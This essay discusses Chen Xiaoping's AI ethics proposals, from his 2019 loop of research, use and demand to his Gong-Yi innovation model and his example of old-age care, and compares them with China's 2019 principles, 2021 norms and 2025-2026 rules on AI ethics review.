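In the December 2019 article in which he sorted AI's risks, Chen wrote that the mission of AI ethics is both to encourage AI to do good and to prevent it from doing harm. According to Hou, Chen wanted ethics to help AI develop in harmony with human well-being. He hoped that new technology and non-technical innovation together would solve both long-standing social problems and those AI creates.

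Preventing harm requires someone with the power to refuse a bad program, such as a hospital that can turn down diagnostic software that misses too many tumours. But refusing bad programs won't produce a good one for a rare disease that companies consider unprofitable. Someone has to notice the need, pay for the work and keep it going for years. Chen's most distinctive proposals are about how to get that kind of work done.

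He has kept to the theme since. The publication list of the USTC robotics laboratory, *2025年论文发表* (2025), includes his article "人工智能三原则" ("Three Principles of AI"). Its subtitle refers to harmonious coexistence between machine intelligence and human well-being, close to his wording of 2019. The list doesn't include the principles themselves.

### A loop of research, use and demand

Chen called his 2019 design 人工智能伦理的全景动态观, roughly "a panoramic and dynamic view of AI ethics". He meant it as a guide for setting up an institution to study the subject. The institution would start from the two-part mission and write ethical principles, then detailed rules for research and for applying the results. Researchers would work within those rules, and businesses would turn the research into products, which would create new social demand and prompt more research.

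Suppose a company sells a device that reminds old people to take their pills. Families like it, and soon want to know whether their parents took the pills. That requires a camera or a sensor in the pillbox, and therefore a rule about who may see the record. Nobody needed that rule when the device only gave reminders, so a code of ethics written once, at the start, would not have covered it.

Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke (2020) also described a cycle at the time, in *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, a survey of AI ethics and governance technology in China. Their cycle covers a single engineering project rather than the whole economy, as Chen's does. A team defines the task, cleans the data, trains a model and tests it against ethical specifications. If the model fails, the team goes back to the design or the data. If it passes, the team monitors it in use and starts again when it breaks a rule.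 The two cycles would fit together, since Chen's institution would write the kind of rules that the engineers need as specifications.

Chen also wanted one kind of research department to develop technology within the ethical rules and a separate kind to write and improve those rules. This would keep engineers from setting the standards for their own work, but the people writing the rules might not know what engineers can build, and the engineers might not understand what a rule is for.

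Fairness illustrates the difficulty. Wu and colleagues list several definitions that researchers use. One might require a lending program to approve the same share of applicants from each group, while another might require it to treat any two people with similar finances alike. They point out that some definitions are incompatible and that researchers have not agreed on which is best. If the ethics department only tells the engineers to be fair, the engineers will make the ethical choice themselves, so Chen's departments could work only if they talked to each other constantly. Wu and colleagues complained that Chinese computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and sociologists still mostly worked separately, and recommended joint teams.

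### What changed in 2020

In September 2020 Chen published a revised design in the journal 《哲学研究》, which he called a structure for an AI ethics system. Hou notes that the paper no longer mentions separate departments for technology and ethics. Instead, it emphasises changing the purpose of innovation. Chen wanted to move from "traditional innovation", which values only economic benefit, to Gong-Yi innovation (公义创新), which also values social benefit and can accommodate different cultural traditions.

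Hou doesn't explain why the departments disappeared. Chen may have dropped the idea, or just left it out of a paper about something else. But the new emphasis fixes a weakness in the 2019 loop, where research reached society through commercial products. Commercial demand depends on what people can afford as well as what they need. A widow who can't afford a care robot needs help as much as a rich widow does, but she doesn't add to the demand for one.

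The paper's subtitle mentions "six issues and their grounds". USTC's reading list gives only the title, and Hou's summary doesn't list the six issues, so their contents remain unconfirmed.

### Two models of innovation

By 2021 Chen was calling the commercial model he wanted to replace "Schumpeterian innovation". The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described this kind of innovation in the early twentieth century. It covers new products, production methods, markets, sources of supply and ways of organising an industry.

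Chen blamed this model for many of AI's ethical risks. He also argued in the abstract of his 2021 article that the model's built-in limits restrict the use of AI on major social problems, and said his article was the first to reveal this.

Economists taught long before AI that markets neglect harms to outsiders and needs that people can't pay to meet. Anything new in Chen's claim must be in how he connects these failures to AI.

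The criticism of the commercial model is also easy to overstate. Commercial innovation has produced plenty of social benefit, including most of the medicines used in care homes. Some of the harm that worries ethicists also has nothing to do with profit. A government office can invade someone's privacy by misusing facial recognition, and changing the commercial model would not solve that problem. China's 2021 ethical norms include an article against the improper use of power by those who manage AI.

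Gong-Yi innovation takes its name from 公义, which combines the characters for "public" and "righteousness". Its biggest difference from ordinary entrepreneurship is that a project must do some good for society, as well as make money, to count as a success.

The goals differ too. In Schumpeter's model, an entrepreneur chooses a goal by guessing what customers will buy. In his abstract, Chen writes of "creatively solving major social problems", which implies that the work starts from a problem, but he doesn't say there who selects it. A ministry might choose hospital waiting times, a university might choose a problem that suits its laboratory, and old people might ask for someone to talk to.

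Lenders and investors pay for a commercial innovation at first, and customers pay in the end. Chen recognised that his alternative, Gong-Yi innovation, needed its own driving force. He says in the abstract that he proposes some ways to build a "dynamic mechanism" for it, but doesn't describe them there. The article's references may offer a clue, as they include a 2002 Stanford dissertation by Siobhan O'Mahony on community-managed software projects. In many such projects, volunteers and company employees maintain programs that anyone can use for free. If Chen had this in mind, the precedent is more encouraging for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, than for care, because helping a thousand old people at night takes a great many carers or machines, and each one costs money.

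### The care of old people

Chen chose old-age care to show what Gong-Yi innovation could do. According to the abstract, he proposes "a solution to the plight of aged care" that illustrates the model's "tremendous potential and effectiveness". The abstract doesn't specify whether the solution relies on robots, a new way of organising carers or both, or who would pay for it.

His other ideas suggest what such a solution would have to deal with. Suppose a man of 85 lives alone, can't get out of bed safely and sometimes forgets to eat. A company following the commercial model might build a lifting robot and sell it to families who can afford one, but it would have little reason to serve a poor village or to arrange for a neighbour to cook. The robot also might not work well, because the man's bedroom is an open setting in Chen's sense.

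A project that began with the man's problem could change more than the machine. It might rearrange the bedroom so that a simple robot can lift him reliably, pay the neighbour to bring lunch, and leave conversation to people. This is an illustration, not Chen's plan, but it fits his interest in non-technical innovation and resembles his 2024 proposal for factories to have engineers alter the workplace before bringing in AI.

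There is no record that anyone has tried his care solution, so its effectiveness is still only a claim. Chen's USTC profile mentions a first place in a competition for robots that help the elderly, but a competition can show only that a robot performs set tasks on the day. A trial of the care proposal would have to follow real households for months to find out whether the old people were safer and less lonely, whether their relatives got more rest, and how much it cost.

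### Conflicts and enforcement

Even with enough money, social goals can conflict. A robot that replaces night staff might make care affordable for hundreds of families but put dozens of carers out of work. Chen raised this trade-off in 2019, but counting social benefit as well as profit doesn't settle it, because affordable care and lost jobs are both social outcomes. His wish to accommodate different cultural traditions creates further room for disagreement. One family may think a child has a duty to care for a parent in person, while another may be glad to have a machine do it.

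Neither Hou's account nor the 2021 abstract gives a rule for settling such conflicts. A fixed formula would probably be a bad idea, but a fair procedure would help. For example, Chen could have specified that carers and old people get a vote on which projects go ahead.

He is clearer about what enforcement lacks. In 2019 he called for compulsory codes of practice, which someone with public authority would have to impose. His USTC profile also lists him as director of a base for innovation in robot technology standards. Standards can make technical advice binding if a law or a buyer's contract requires them.

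### How his ideas compare with national policy

On 17 June 2019, six months before Chen published his design, a national committee on AI governance issued eight principles for responsible AI. Wu and colleagues say that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee that year. The principles cover harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, security and control, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. They did not give anyone the power to punish companies that ignored them.

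Chen would object to little in the list. Agile governance means adjusting the rules as the technology changes, which is also the purpose of his loop. But the resemblance isn't evidence that he influenced the list, because his article came later. If either text borrowed from the other, it was Chen's.

The same committee went into more detail in the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (《新一代人工智能伦理规范》) of 25 September 2021. The norms set six basic requirements, including human well-being, privacy and human control, and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Users have the right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction and to stop a system at any time. Suppliers must state what their products can and can't do. Users should understand where a product is suitable, which makes sense if AI depends on its setting as much as Chen believes.

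The norms put the public interest first and encourage people to use AI on practical social problems, so they include both halves of Chen's mission. Managers must also avoid chasing quick results. But the norms are much more favorable to the market than he is. Suppliers must obey market rules, respect intellectual property and avoid monopolies over data or platforms. These rules are meant to keep commercial competition orderly, whereas Chen thinks the commercial model itself is part of the problem.

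Enforcement of these norms is also weak. The committee interprets them and guides their use, but the text contains no penalties. It allows learned societies, which would include an association such as CAAI, to write more specific norms of their own.

The third document has legal force behind it. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures on AI ethics for public comment, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Ten government departments issued a final trial version on 2 April 2026, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), and the ministry started a pilot programme on 9 May, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* (2026)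 records.

Under the draft, for example, a university team that wants to build a robot to lift frail patients would submit the project for ethics review. The team's leader applies to the university's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the university has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, the data and the expected users. It must also assess the risks of intended use, misuse and abuse, and explain how the team will control them.

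At least five committee members, who together have expertise in AI, its applications, ethics and law, meet to consider the project. They normally have 30 days to approve it, reject it or ask for changes. A highly autonomous system that makes decisions affecting someone's safety, as this robot probably would, then goes to a panel of outside experts, which has another 30 days to review it. If the project goes ahead, the committee checks on it at least every six months and can suspend it. Anyone who breaks the rules can be punished under the national law on scientific and technological progress and other laws.

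The final version keeps at least part of this approach. MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026) reports that this version requires universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies to set up ethics compliance systems. Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness and whether people can control and trust the system, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) reports that the sensitive cases still include systems that shape public opinion and those that combine humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour or health.

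This is much closer to the compulsory system that Chen asked for in 2019. The draft also addresses the three causes of ethical problems that he named in 2021. Officials can update the list of sensitive projects, so the rules don't have to lag as far behind the technology. Developers have to consider ethical risks before they start, and repeat reviews may catch long-term effects that nobody predicted. These similarities don't show that the ministries had read him, since a competent drafter could have reached the same measures by studying medical ethics committees.

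He might still object to the draft's requirement that designs be reliable enough to withstand "open environments" and extreme conditions. In Chen's view, current methods suit only closed settings, so it is often safer to change the setting. A review committee that shared this view would ask the robotics team to simplify the patient's room before asking for a more capable robot.

A second difference is independence. The draft tells organisations to protect their committees' independence, but those organisations also provide the committees' staff, offices and money. A company's committee may find it hard to reject a product whose revenue pays its members' salaries. Chen's 2019 plan for separate departments would face the same problem if both departments worked for one employer.

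The measures also do far more for the preventive half of his mission than for the other half. Reviewers ask whether a project has social value, a test that the final version keeps, according to GMT8 Press (2026). But they can only judge the projects people submit. If nobody applies to build a lifting robot for poor villages, the committee can't approve one. The draft promises small companies more support for handling ethics, but that wouldn't pay for the robot.
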